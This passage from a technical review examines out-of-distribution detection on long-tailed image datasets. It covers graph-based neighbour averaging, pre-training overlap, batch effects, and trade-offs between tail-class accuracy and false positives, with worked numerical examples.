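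PC-ERM's short training might explain part of the gap. Judging by the efficiency scores, PASCL trained roughly 30 times as long. But COCL without outliers reached 77.70% with only three or four times as much training as PC-ERM. Peng and colleagues call ImageNet-100-LT a boundary case and do not claim that HPM can replace specialised training. When the unknown objects resemble the known ones, a better distance score does not make up for what the plain classifier's features lack.

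## The view that rare classes need information from pre-training and from neighbouring images

If a network's features lack the information that separates trucks from outliers, no score computed from them can recover it, and fifty truck photographs limit what a network can learn, whatever the training loss. Udayangani and colleagues (WACV 2025) therefore take features from a network pre-trained on a much larger collection of images, then adjust each image's features using those of similar images. Peng and colleagues argue instead that a plain classifier's features already contain much of the information needed to detect outliers.

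The argument for pre-training is that rare classes have few images to learn from. A large collection contains many vehicles, animals and backgrounds, so a network pre-trained on it can extract useful features of trucks before it trains on any of the fifty truck images. The argument for using neighbouring images is that earlier methods process images one at a time, or compare a few within a batch, and so ignore how the whole dataset is arranged.

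### Features from a pre-trained network

Earlier work had already found evidence that pre-training helps with both class imbalance and out-of-distribution detection. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained a network on Downsampled ImageNet, the 1,000-class ImageNet collection shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 whose class sizes ran from 5,000 down to 250. Error on the smaller classes was 8.8%, compared with 26.0% for a network trained from scratch. SMOTE, which creates new examples of rare classes by interpolating between existing ones, only reduced it to 21.7%.

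On balanced CIFAR-100, pre-training raised the AUROC of the MSP score from 69.4% to 83.1%. They did not test detection on imbalanced data.

Udayangani and colleagues combine the two. For the CIFAR sets, they pre-train a ResNet18 on Downsampled ImageNet for 100 epochs and use the 512 features it computes for each image. For ImageNet-LT, they use 2,048 features per image from a ResNet50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. In both cases they freeze the pre-trained weights, except in the batch normalisation layers.

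### Batch statistics for the new data

Each batch normalisation layer standardises a value $x$ inside the network using a stored mean and variance:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu_{\text{running}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{running}}+\epsilon}} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The stored values come from the pre-training images, so they may not fit new ones. Suppose a value averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet, but averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3 on CIFAR images. The old statistics then produce outputs centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 3, while the later layers expect 0 and 1.

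Udayangani and colleagues fix this with a step they call Gaussianization, which fine-tunes the batch normalisation layers for 20 epochs on all the training data, including the auxiliary outliers. The name is too strong, because standardising values changes their mean and spread but leaves a skewed distribution skewed. The step probably changes more than the stored means and variances, because it uses a learning rate and updating those statistics doesn't require one. It may also train the scale and shift that each layer applies after standardising.

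PASCL has a second set of these layers so that its classifier can avoid statistics computed partly from outliers. Udayangani and colleagues use the same mixed statistics for both classification and out-of-distribution detection. Classification is more accurate with the mixed statistics than with the old ImageNet ones, but the paper does not compare them with statistics from known images alone.

### The graph and the graph convolutional network

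Udayangani and colleagues then compute the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of training images, both known images and auxiliary outliers, and link each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours. They use $k=7$ for the CIFAR sets and $k=2$ for ImageNet-LT.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) then updates the features of each image using those of the images linked to it. The update comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

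$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I .$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ holds the features of image $i$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the pre-trained features. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two images are linked, and adding the identity matrix $I$ links each image to itself. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each image, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as one that sets negative values to zero. For a single image, the update is

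$$h_i' = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{h_j\,W}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\right),$$

where $N(i)$ contains the neighbours of image $i$, and $d_i$ is its number of links, counting the link to itself. If every image has eight links, this is a plain average of eight feature vectors, multiplied by the weights. The division by link counts keeps the calculation stable when several layers are stacked.

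The GCN has three layers, so an image's output depends on images up to three links away. If every image had exactly seven neighbours, the output could depend on about 300 other images. Udayangani and colleagues train the GCN with the outlier exposure loss at weight 0.5 and use MSP as the OOD score. Their loss does not correct for class frequencies.

At test time, the method discards the training graph and builds a new one from all the test images, both known and unknown. The learned weights stay the same, but each test image's neighbours are now other test images.

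Kipf and Welling designed the update for data such as scientific papers linked by citations, where the links carry information that the text of a paper does not. Links computed from the features add no such information. *Geometric graphs from data to aid classification tasks with graph convolutional networks* (2020) also notes that classification with this type of graph relies solely on the features. The test graph does add the position of the other test images, which an ordinary detector never uses.

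### An example of averaging over neighbours

Suppose one feature averages 1 for trucks and −1 for some kind of outlier, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A classifier that splits the groups at zero misclassifies 15.9% of images. Averaging each image's value with those of seven neighbours reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.35$ if the random variation in the eight values is independent. The distance between the groups' averages then depends on how many neighbours come from the other group.

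| Neighbours from the wrong group | Average for trucks | Images on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| 1 of 7 | 0.75 | 1.7% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.25 | 24.0% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00 | 50.0% |

With up to two wrong neighbours, averaging reduces errors. With three, it does worse than leaving the images alone.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, analysed this balance for two classes of equal size. If two images of the same class are linked with probability $p$ and two of different classes with probability $q$, each round of averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by

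$$\frac{p-q}{p+q} .$$

With six right values and two wrong ones, each round of averaging halves the distance between the classes, so three rounds leave an eighth of it. The noise falls only as long as each round brings in images that earlier rounds had not reached. Beyond some depth, more averaging does more harm than good, which is called oversmoothing. A GCN's weights can scale the distance back up, but they scale up the remaining noise with it.

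Real graphs depart from this model in two ways. First, links built from features are not independent of the noise. An untypical truck tends to be linked to images that are untypical in the same way, so averaging over them removes less of the error. Second, the share of a truck's links that lead to other trucks depends on class sizes. In a graph of 50 trucks and 5,000 airplanes, where a truck is 20 times as likely to link to any given truck as to any given airplane, only about 16% of its links lead to trucks. With 1,000 images of each class, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, the same preference gives about 95%. A balanced test graph is therefore much more favourable to rare classes than the training graph.

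### How much each part contributes

The full method reaches an AUROC of 97.43% on CIFAR10-LT, 85.09% on CIFAR100-LT and 74.76% on ImageNet-LT, the highest in the paper's comparison on all three. A much simpler detector, a pre-trained network fine-tuned on the long-tailed data and scored with MSP, comes second each time, at 94.10%, 79.04% and 72.27%. This simpler detector beats EAT and COCL, which had no pre-training. Udayangani and colleagues did not rerun EAT and COCL from pre-trained weights, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the special losses in those two methods would still help.

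The ablations are more informative. The table combines the paper's component tests with a control experiment that replaces the GCN with an ordinary network of the same depth and size. "Pre-trained, adjusted" means pre-trained features with the new batch statistics. Udayangani and colleagues define FPR95 as the false acceptance rate, but some figures for older methods, including the top row of this table, are false rejection rates.

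| Features | Classifier | CIFAR10-LT: FPR95 | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: FPR95 | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | linear | 34.65 | 84.92 | 62.80 | 68.89 | 60.98 | 18.04 |
| From scratch | GCN | 39.22 | 76.84 | 56.62 | 68.58 | 57.66 | 23.82 |
| Pre-trained | linear | 36.36 | 92.92 | 59.76 | 71.23 | 74.92 | 25.84 |
| Pre-trained | GCN | 14.28 | 90.15 | 83.22 | 58.88 | 69.45 | 39.51 |
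| Pre-trained, adjusted | linear | 34.06 | 94.18 | 66.28 | 64.11 | 77.94 | 33.38 |
| Pre-trained, adjusted | same depth, no graph | 15.90 | 94.64 | 80.61 | 53.88 | 79.12 | 44.13 |
| Pre-trained, adjusted | GCN | 10.60 | 90.71 | 88.76 | 50.34 | 74.76 | 51.17 |

Replacing a linear classifier with the GCN lowers FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT from 34.06% to 10.60%, and most of that drop comes from the network's depth rather than the graph. A deeper network without the graph lowers FPR95 by 18.2 points, and adding the graph lowers it by another 5.3. On CIFAR100-LT, depth lowers it by 10.2 points and the graph by 3.5. The graph has a larger effect on tail accuracy, adding 8.2 points on CIFAR10-LT and 7.0 on CIFAR100-LT, but depth still adds more.

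Without pre-training, the graph helps little. On features trained from scratch, it raises FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT and lowers tail accuracy by 6 points. On CIFAR100-LT, FPR95 barely changes, though tail accuracy improves by 6 points. This is expected from the averaging example, because if trucks already overlap with outliers in feature space, many of a truck's nearest neighbours are outliers, and averaging pulls the truck's features further towards them.

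The adjusted batch statistics also help more with the GCN than with the linear classifier, probably because better features improve the choice of neighbours. On CIFAR100-LT, they raise tail accuracy by 11.7 points with the GCN and 7.5 with the linear classifier.

The loss on auxiliary outliers, a focus of earlier methods, contributes little to this method's performance. When Udayangani and colleagues set its weight to zero, FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT rose only from 10.60% to 12.10%, and tail accuracy stayed at 88.7%. But the outliers remained in the training graph, so the method could still use them as neighbours.

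### Evidence for the scarcity explanation

The graph method gets only slightly worse when CIFAR-10 training data become long-tailed. Its FPR95 rises from 8.86% on the full balanced CIFAR-10 to 10.60% on CIFAR10-LT, and its accuracy falls from 91.40% to 89.74%. With the same change in data, outlier exposure trained from scratch worsens by about 20 points on each measure. On CIFAR-100, the graph method worsens more, with FPR95 rising from 43.62% to 50.34% and accuracy falling from 70.37% to 62.97%, but still much less than outlier exposure.

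This supports the view that rare classes suffer because the network has too few images to learn their features from. Pre-training doesn't change the class imbalance in the training data, so its benefit can't come from correcting that imbalance.

It does not refute the argument about frequencies, though. As calculated earlier, the skewed frequencies require a truck's density to be 248 times higher under its own class than under the outliers. Many trucks fall short of that ratio when the features leave trucks and outliers overlapping. Better features reduce the overlap, so the ratio for a typical truck can be far above 248, and the skewed frequencies then hardly matter.

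The graph method loses some accuracy on balanced data. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 91.40%, compared with 93.64% for outlier exposure trained from scratch and 95.91% for a fine-tuned pre-trained network without a graph. Udayangani and colleagues attribute a small loss of accuracy to using more neighbours in the graph.

### More neighbours for head and tail images

The graph raises tail accuracy on CIFAR10-LT but lowers head accuracy from 94.64% to 90.71%. On CIFAR100-LT, head accuracy falls by 4.4 points. When Udayangani and colleagues increased the number of neighbours $k$ on CIFAR10-LT, head accuracy dropped while tail and overall accuracy kept rising. They attribute the drop to oversmoothing. A typical image from a head class such as airplane already has good features, and mixing in more neighbours blurs them, while a poorly represented truck image has more to gain from its neighbours.

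The change in class sizes between the two graphs may also contribute. In the training graph, an airplane image has 4,999 other airplanes to link to and few trucks it could link to by mistake. In the test graph, it has 999 other airplanes, and there are as many trucks as airplanes. A truck image goes from 49 possible partners of its own class to 999. A test graph with the training set's class frequencies would show how much of the shift from head to tail comes from this change, but Udayangani and colleagues do not report one.

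They also do not report results for the same-depth network with logit adjustment. That network was trained without correcting for class frequencies, and its tail accuracy on CIFAR10-LT is 14 points below its head accuracy. Calibrating COCL after training raised its tail accuracy by 20 points without a graph, so a similar correction to the ordinary network might close much of its gap with the GCN.

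### Dependence on the test batch

A deployed system rarely has thousands of images to process at once, so Udayangani and colleagues divided the test images into random batches and built a separate graph for each. The table compares some of the results from these batches with those of the classifiers that need no graph.

| Images in the test graph | CIFAR10-LT: FPR95 | Tail accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: FPR95 | Tail accuracy |
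|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16.43 | 78.50 | 77.66 | 17.68 |
| 1,024 | 14.13 | 83.90 | 69.90 | 26.59 |
| 2,048 | 13.01 | 85.80 | 62.14 | 35.56 |
| 8,192 | 11.29 | 87.90 | 53.30 | 46.90 |
| all | 10.60 | 88.76 | 50.34 | 51.17 |
| no graph, same depth | 15.90 | 80.61 | 53.88 | 44.13 |
| no graph, linear | 34.06 | 66.28 | 64.11 | 33.38 |

The paper's claim that the method performs nearly as well in batches as on the full test set is fair for CIFAR10-LT with batches of a thousand images or more. On CIFAR100-LT with batches of 512, the GCN does worse than the linear classifier on both measures, and its overall accuracy is 32.90%, against 55.66%.

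The collapse happens because there are too few images of each known class. If all 512 images came from known classes, there would be about five per class. If half are CIFAR-10 outliers, there are between two and three, and if the mixture follows the sizes of the CIFAR-100 and Places365 test sets, there is about one. Each image still gets seven neighbours, so in both mixtures most of them must belong to other classes or be outliers. This is well past the point at which averaging does harm in the example above.

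CIFAR10-LT has a tenth as many classes as CIFAR100-LT, so an even mixture of 512 images contains about 26 per class, enough to supply seven correct neighbours. On CIFAR100-LT, the GCN overtakes the linear classifier on FPR95 and tail accuracy at a batch size of 2,048, where an even mixture has about ten images per class. It needs a batch size of 8,192 to overtake the same-depth network on those two measures, and its overall accuracy is still lower.

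These batches are also balanced across the known classes. A batch of 512 known images that followed the training frequencies of CIFAR10-LT would contain about two trucks. In a skin clinic that sees one case of Merkel-cell carcinoma a month, the photograph of that case would have no neighbours of its own class, however large the day's batch.

Outliers also benefit from neighbouring images, because the test graph contains thousands of images from the same outlier collection, and these can link to one another. The graph's effect on individual outlier sets is only partly consistent with this. Each cell gives FPR95 first for the same-depth network without a graph, then for the GCN.

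| Outliers | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.61 → 0.67 | 18.89 → 10.19 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 4.87 → 0.74 | 68.22 → 59.57 |
| Texture | 3.21 → 1.10 | 39.54 → 39.32 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 14.86 → 5.89 | 60.41 → 58.87 |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 28.66 → 19.93 | 65.46 → 63.48 |
| The other CIFAR set (objects) | 41.16 → 35.28 | 70.79 → 70.62 |

On CIFAR100-LT, house numbers and LSUN scenes account for four fifths of the average gain. House numbers look alike, so they make good neighbours for one another. But similarity within a collection can't be the whole explanation, because Places365 also consists of scenes, like LSUN, and gains only 1.5 points. The graph makes no difference for object photographs from CIFAR-10, the outliers closest to the known classes.

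The same difficulty arises with graph data. *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes* (2023) points out that passing information along links lets known and unknown items alter each other's features. In *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Sun, Ma and colleagues passed OOD scores along the links instead of features, and found that this can fail when links between known and unknown items dominate.

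Including the training images in the test graph would reduce the dependence on the batch, because a test image could always link to known examples. A test image of a truck would still have at most fifty labelled trucks to link to. *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) builds its graph from labelled and unlabelled images together, though it then cuts the graph into clusters and does not specifically address long-tailed data.

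The test graph also slows inference. On CIFAR100-LT, the method takes 2.1 milliseconds per test image, compared with 0.11 for outlier exposure. It trains in 533 seconds, compared with 690 for outlier exposure, but the 533 seconds don't include the 100 epochs of pre-training.

### Results on ImageNet-LT

The graph method's advantage is smaller on ImageNet-LT, and its FPR95 of 82.42% is worse than that of a simpler nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour distance from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), applied to a fine-tuned pre-trained network, has an FPR95 of 78.14%. The graph method has the higher AUROC, 74.76% against 70.65%, so which detector is better depends on the threshold. Both methods use neighbours, but the nearest-neighbour score finds them among the training images, so its result for one test image does not depend on other test images.

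Tail accuracy is 38.31%, one point above the best earlier method, the balanced energy loss of Choi and colleagues. Head accuracy is 64.84%, well below COCL's 74.17%. Udayangani and colleagues did not test a network of the same depth without a graph on this benchmark, so it is unknown how much the graph itself contributes there.

### Overlap between pre-training and test data

A pre-trained network may already have seen what it is tested on. Udayangani and colleagues write that they chose their pre-trained models to avoid such leakage, but this is hard to accept for Tiny ImageNet, one of their six outlier sets. Tiny ImageNet consists of 200 ImageNet classes, and the ResNet18 was pre-trained with labels on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including those that later serve as unknown objects.

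Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika were more careful to avoid overlap. They removed those 200 classes from the pre-training data in every experiment on Tiny ImageNet, and none of their outlier sets contained images from Downsampled ImageNet. With Tiny ImageNet as the set of known classes, pre-training raised AUROC by only 2.1 points, compared with 13.7 on CIFAR-100, where they had removed no classes. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this contrast is only weak evidence of how much overlap contributes to the gain.

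The overlap does not seem to explain the average on CIFAR10-LT. Without Tiny ImageNet, the mean FPR95 over the other five outlier sets is 8.7%, lower than the mean over all six. The method's AUROC gain over EAT is also about as large on CIFAR-100 objects (6.2 points) as on Tiny ImageNet (6.5 points).

Overlap between the pre-training data and the known classes could matter more. ImageNet contains many kinds of truck, ship, bird and dog, so pre-training supplies labelled examples of the classes that CIFAR10-LT makes rare. To test this, Udayangani and colleagues repeated an experiment from the 2019 paper and removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data.

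| Pre-training classes | AUROC | FPR95 | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 97.43 | 10.60 | 90.71 | 88.76 |
| Without the 153 related to CIFAR-10 | 96.55 | 14.66 | 88.95 | 86.60 |

They call this a small degradation, and most of the benefit of pre-training remains. But FPR95 rises by 4.1 points, nearly as much as the graph had lowered it. The test also leaves the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes in place, except any among the 153, so it addresses overlap with the known classes but not with the outliers.

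The question is more serious for ImageNet-LT, because its training images are a subset of ImageNet. Udayangani and colleagues do not state which images their DINO network was trained on, but commonly used DINO networks were trained on the full ImageNet training set without labels. Such a network has been trained on hundreds of images of a class for which ImageNet-LT provides five, so its features would not come from long-tailed data.

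The reduced pre-training set is a more realistic guide for a rare disease, because general photograph collections contain few or no examples of one. But even the classes left in that set were everyday objects and animals, like those in CIFAR-10. MARVEL, the medical system by Anudeep and Sundaresan, was also pre-trained on ImageNet, but it still accepted most images from withheld diseases and tissues.

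### Larger pre-trained models

Better pre-training can achieve more than the graph does. Udayangani and colleagues replaced the ResNet18 with ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the whole network. Without the graph, this network's FPR95 was 7.66% on CIFAR10-LT and 37.51% on CIFAR100-LT, both lower than the ResNet18's with the graph. Adding the graph lowered these figures further, to 4.36% and 28.31%, and raised tail accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 50.86% to 63.61%. The overlap with Tiny ImageNet also applies to this network.

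Web-scale training data contain far more kinds of object than ImageNet, but they are long-tailed. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied classification with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and two later versions trained on other collections. Before fine-tuning, any two of these models differed in accuracy on the same class of scene by 10 to 12 points on average. Because the models share an architecture, Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to which classes were rare in each pre-training collection.

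Fine-tuning narrowed these gaps but did not close them, and accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. Logit adjustment dealt with the imbalance in the fine-tuning data but not the one in the pre-training data, and it lowered accuracy on classes that were common in fine-tuning but rare in pre-training. Adjusting the classifier's outputs does not supply the information missing for these classes. Chen and colleagues did not test outlier detection, but a detector built on the same features would lack the same information.

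The choice of score still matters with these models. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026), a July preprint, compares two ways of modelling the density of CLIP features. The first fits a single Gaussian to all the features, so unusual but valid images score as outliers because they lie far from the overall mean. Its FPR95 rose from 67.76% to 75.05% when the known test images came only from rare concepts. The second fits a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which gives separate groups of images their own centres. Its FPR95 fell from 48.00% on all known images to 33.48% on the rare ones, so the rare images were easier to separate from outliers than the average known image.

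## Whether tail-class accuracy and false positives trade off

A trade-off between rare classes and false positives can mean several things. Rejecting fewer tail images may mean accepting more outliers. Raising tail accuracy may worsen outlier detection, or it may lower accuracy on the head classes. Only the first effect follows from the choice of threshold. The other two depend on how the network learns and how the system computes its labels and scores.

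### One threshold for all images

An invented example shows how the threshold links the two errors. Each image gets a confidence score, which is high for images that look known. The scores follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 for outliers, 1.5 for tail images and 3 for head images. Half of the known images are tail images. The AUROC is 98% for the head and 86% for the tail, about the same gap as Miao and colleagues measured for outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT.

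| Mean tail score | Threshold | Outliers accepted | Tail images rejected | Head images rejected | All known images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.64 | 5% | 56% | 9% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 42% | 10% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 9% | 22% |
| 2.0 | 0.66 | 25% | 9% | 1% | 5% |

The top two rows use the same score. Lowering the threshold from 1.64 to 0.20 makes the detector accept 46 more of every 100 tail images, but also 37 more of every 100 outliers. No threshold in between avoids this trade-off, because tail images and outliers with the same score are accepted or rejected together.

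A better score moves the whole curve. For example, if training raises the mean tail score from 1.5 to 2, the false rejection rate falls from 32% to 22% and the false acceptance rate from 42% to 25%. Tail accuracy is not involved in any of this, because moving the threshold doesn't change any labels.

### A separate threshold for tail predictions

A detector could use a lower threshold for images that the classifier assigns to a tail class. The threshold has to depend on the predicted class because the true class is unknown, so the benefit depends on which classes the classifier predicts for outliers.

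In the same example, suppose that the classifier always puts a known image in the correct half of the classes and that an outlier's score does not depend on its label. The table gives the pair of thresholds that rejects the fewest known images while catching 95% of outliers.

| Outliers given tail labels | Threshold for head labels | Threshold for tail labels | Tail images rejected | Head images rejected | All known images rejected |
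|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any share, one threshold | 1.64 | 1.64 | 56% | 9% | 32% |
| 50% | 1.87 | 1.48 | 49% | 13% | 31% |
| 10% | 2.08 | 0.44 | 14% | 18% | 16% |

If outliers split evenly between head and tail labels, separate thresholds gain almost nothing. Setting them to reject the same share of images from both groups would reject 42% of each, which is worse overall than a single threshold. If only a tenth of the outliers get tail labels, a lenient tail threshold lets in few outliers, and the false rejection rate halves.

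Real detectors are probably closer to the favourable case, since most of the missed outliers that Liu and colleagues counted had head labels. But the same bias towards head labels also affects known images. If 30% of the tail images in the last row got head labels, those images would face the stricter threshold, raising the share of tail images rejected from 14% to 32% and the overall rate from 16% to 25%.

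Better tail accuracy therefore makes separate thresholds more useful, unless it comes from giving tail labels to everything. Logit adjustment moves both trucks and outliers towards tail classes, which pushes the detector back towards the even split.

A separate threshold for each class is also hard to estimate, because finding the score that 95% of a class exceeds takes far more than the five training images that the rarest CIFAR100-LT classes have. A single threshold for all tail classes is easier to estimate but ignores differences between those classes.

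### Long-tail corrections combined with detectors

To test whether better tail accuracy makes detection worse, Wang and colleagues added three standard corrections for class imbalance to outlier exposure and measured both. The corrections were re-weighting, weight normalisation and logit adjustment. Re-weighting gives rare classes more weight in the training loss. Weight normalisation divides each final-layer weight vector $w_c$ by $\lVert w_c\rVert^{\tau}$, which shrinks the long vectors that common classes tend to acquire.

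Miao and colleagues tried the same corrections with a plain outlier class. Each cell gives the AUROC, false acceptance rate and accuracy from their comparison.

| Correction | Outlier exposure, CIFAR10-LT | Outlier class, CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure, CIFAR100-LT | Outlier class, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.76 / 53.19 / 73.59 | 89.91 / 41.13 / 74.48 | 73.52 / 86.30 / 39.42 | 73.56 / 81.93 / 41.54 |
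| Re-weighting | 89.34 / 56.24 / 70.35 | 90.45 / 38.86 / 74.84 | 73.08 / 87.22 / 39.45 | 74.23 / 79.45 / 42.06 |
| Weight normalisation | 89.58 / 52.84 / 73.33 | 90.95 / 37.91 / 75.14 | 73.62 / 86.02 / 40.87 | 74.57 / 81.27 / 44.21 |
| Logit adjustment | 89.46 / 53.38 / 73.93 | 91.56 / 36.50 / 76.67 | 73.44 / 86.13 / 42.06 | 74.77 / 80.33 / 43.02 |

With outlier exposure, the corrections hardly help detection. On CIFAR100-LT, logit adjustment raises accuracy by 2.6 points and leaves AUROC and the false acceptance rate almost unchanged, so there is almost no trade-off. On CIFAR10-LT, it raises accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is too little to test for one. Re-weighting makes both accuracy and detection worse on CIFAR10-LT, so it doesn't show a trade-off either.

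Wang and colleagues measured the false rejection rate instead, and logit adjustment changed it by less than half a point on either dataset. However, the two papers are not independent evidence. Their accuracies for outlier exposure with each correction agree almost to the last digit, so Miao and colleagues probably reused the same models or results.

With an outlier class, all three corrections improve accuracy and detection on both datasets, but a large gain in accuracy does not guarantee a large gain in detection, or the reverse. Logit adjustment does best on CIFAR10-LT, where it adds 2.2 points of accuracy and cuts the false acceptance rate by 4.6 points. On CIFAR100-LT, weight normalisation gives the highest accuracy but barely lowers the false acceptance rate, while re-weighting gives the lowest false acceptance rate but adds only half a point of accuracy.

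These figures are for accuracy over all classes. COCL's calibration and the feature calibration by He and colleagues are more direct evidence, because each improved both tail accuracy and detection.

A system can also raise tail accuracy without affecting detection if it chooses the label from adjusted logits and computes the OOD score from the original ones. PASCL applies this principle by using separate branches for labels and scores. Raising tail accuracy can harm detection only when both tasks use the same outputs or when training for one changes weights that the other uses.

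### Accuracy and detection across models

Wei and colleagues claim that how well a classifier detects outliers is not strongly correlated with its accuracy on known classes. They were responding to Vaze and colleagues (2022), who found that a very accurate classifier can beat many specialised detectors when its largest logit is used as the detection score.

To test this on long-tailed data, Wei and colleagues trained two classification methods, RIDE and GLMC, with and without EAT, their method that uses several outlier classes. For models trained on CIFAR-100 images, they averaged detection results over six outlier sets.

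| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 48.49 | 66.18 | 77.73 |
| RIDE with EAT | 47.94 | 72.41 | 71.99 |
| GLMC | 54.51 | 65.01 | 79.65 |
| GLMC with EAT | 52.30 | 73.07 | 69.31 |

GLMC classifies 6 points more images correctly than RIDE but detects outliers slightly worse, so higher accuracy alone does not ensure better detection. Two classifiers are too few to establish how strongly accuracy and detection are correlated. Adding EAT lowers accuracy by 0.6 points for RIDE and 2.2 for GLMC, while raising AUROC by 6 to 8 points. This is the clearest sign of a trade-off in these results, but the loss of accuracy is small and is not reported separately for head and tail classes.

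Peng and colleagues report accuracy and several OOD scores for the same trained networks, which allows a broader test. The correlations below are calculated from their figures for the seven models trained without outliers.

| Score | Correlation of AUROC with accuracy, CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| HPM | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only two of the six correlations do, those for MSP on CIFAR10-LT and for HPM (the distance score with scaled features and pooled covariance) on CIFAR100-LT. But all six are positive, so if anything, more accurate models tend to be better detectors. The claim by Wei and colleagues fits the energy score on CIFAR100-LT but does not hold for every score.

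The models also differ in architecture details, losses and training length, any of which could affect both accuracy and detection. Four methods appear both with and without outliers in training on two datasets, which gives eight pairs for a closer comparison. With the energy score, accuracy and AUROC move in the same direction in seven of the eight. Outliers raise EAT's accuracy on CIFAR10-LT by 6.1 points and its AUROC by 12.9, but lower PATT's by 3.2 and 8.4. Accuracy and AUROC also move together in seven pairs with MSP and in seven with HPM, though the exception with HPM is a different pair.

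If classification and detection generally conflicted, more pairs should have shown one improving while the other got worse. But the pairs vary the use of outliers in training, not tail accuracy, and a method that trains poorly without its intended losses would do worse at both tasks.

### Head accuracy against tail accuracy

For a fixed network, adjusting the logits to raise tail accuracy lowers head accuracy. In another invented example, a single feature has a mean of −1 for airplanes and 1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the training set has 100 airplanes for every truck. Logit adjustment of strength $\tau$ labels an image as a truck when the feature exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\tau)\log 100$.

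| Strength $\tau$ | Trucks labelled correctly | Airplanes labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 98% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 44% |

The first half of the correction raises accuracy on trucks by 34 points and lowers it on airplanes by less than 2. Beyond $\tau = 1$, the losses on airplanes exceed the gains on trucks. If better features moved the averages to −2 and 2, both classes would reach 98% accuracy at $\tau = 1$, so this trade-off also disappears when the whole network improves.

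In published results, higher tail accuracy sometimes comes with higher head accuracy and sometimes with lower. On ImageNet-LT, EAT reaches 59.46% on head classes and 34.12% on tail classes, which is 5.2 and 13.2 points higher than outlier exposure. PASCL's tail accuracy is 2.1 points higher than EAT's, but its head accuracy is 4.7 points lower. Adding neighbours to Udayangani and colleagues' graph also raised tail accuracy but lowered head accuracy.

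Research on long-tailed classification without outliers treats the trade-off between head and tail performance as a central problem. *Long-Tailed Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* calls it a seesaw dilemma and attributes it to imbalanced gradients, which make training overcorrect or undercorrect for rare classes. *Two Fists, One Heart* also treats head and tail performance as separate objectives and combines several training strategies to improve both. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2025) write in *TS-MOF* that existing methods still have difficulty balancing the two. Their method separates feature learning from classifier adaptation.

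### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of a loss points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Two losses conflict when their gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a negative dot product, because a small gradient step that lowers one loss then raises the other.

A common remedy is to remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

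$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1^{\top}g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2 \qquad \text{if } g_1^{\top}g_2 < 0,$$

and likewise for $g_2$. For example, let the classification gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the outlier gradient $(-1, 2)$. Their sum is $(0, 2)$, and a small step against it lowers the outlier loss but leaves the classification loss unchanged. After the correction, the gradients are $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(0, 2)$, which sum to $(0.8, 2.4)$. A step against this sum lowers the outlier loss by as much as before and also lowers the classification loss.

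Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that such conflicts are common in long-tailed classification and make the learned features worse. *LTRL* (2024) includes a correction for conflicts between its losses and reports gains of 1 to 5% over earlier classification methods. Neither result concerns outliers.

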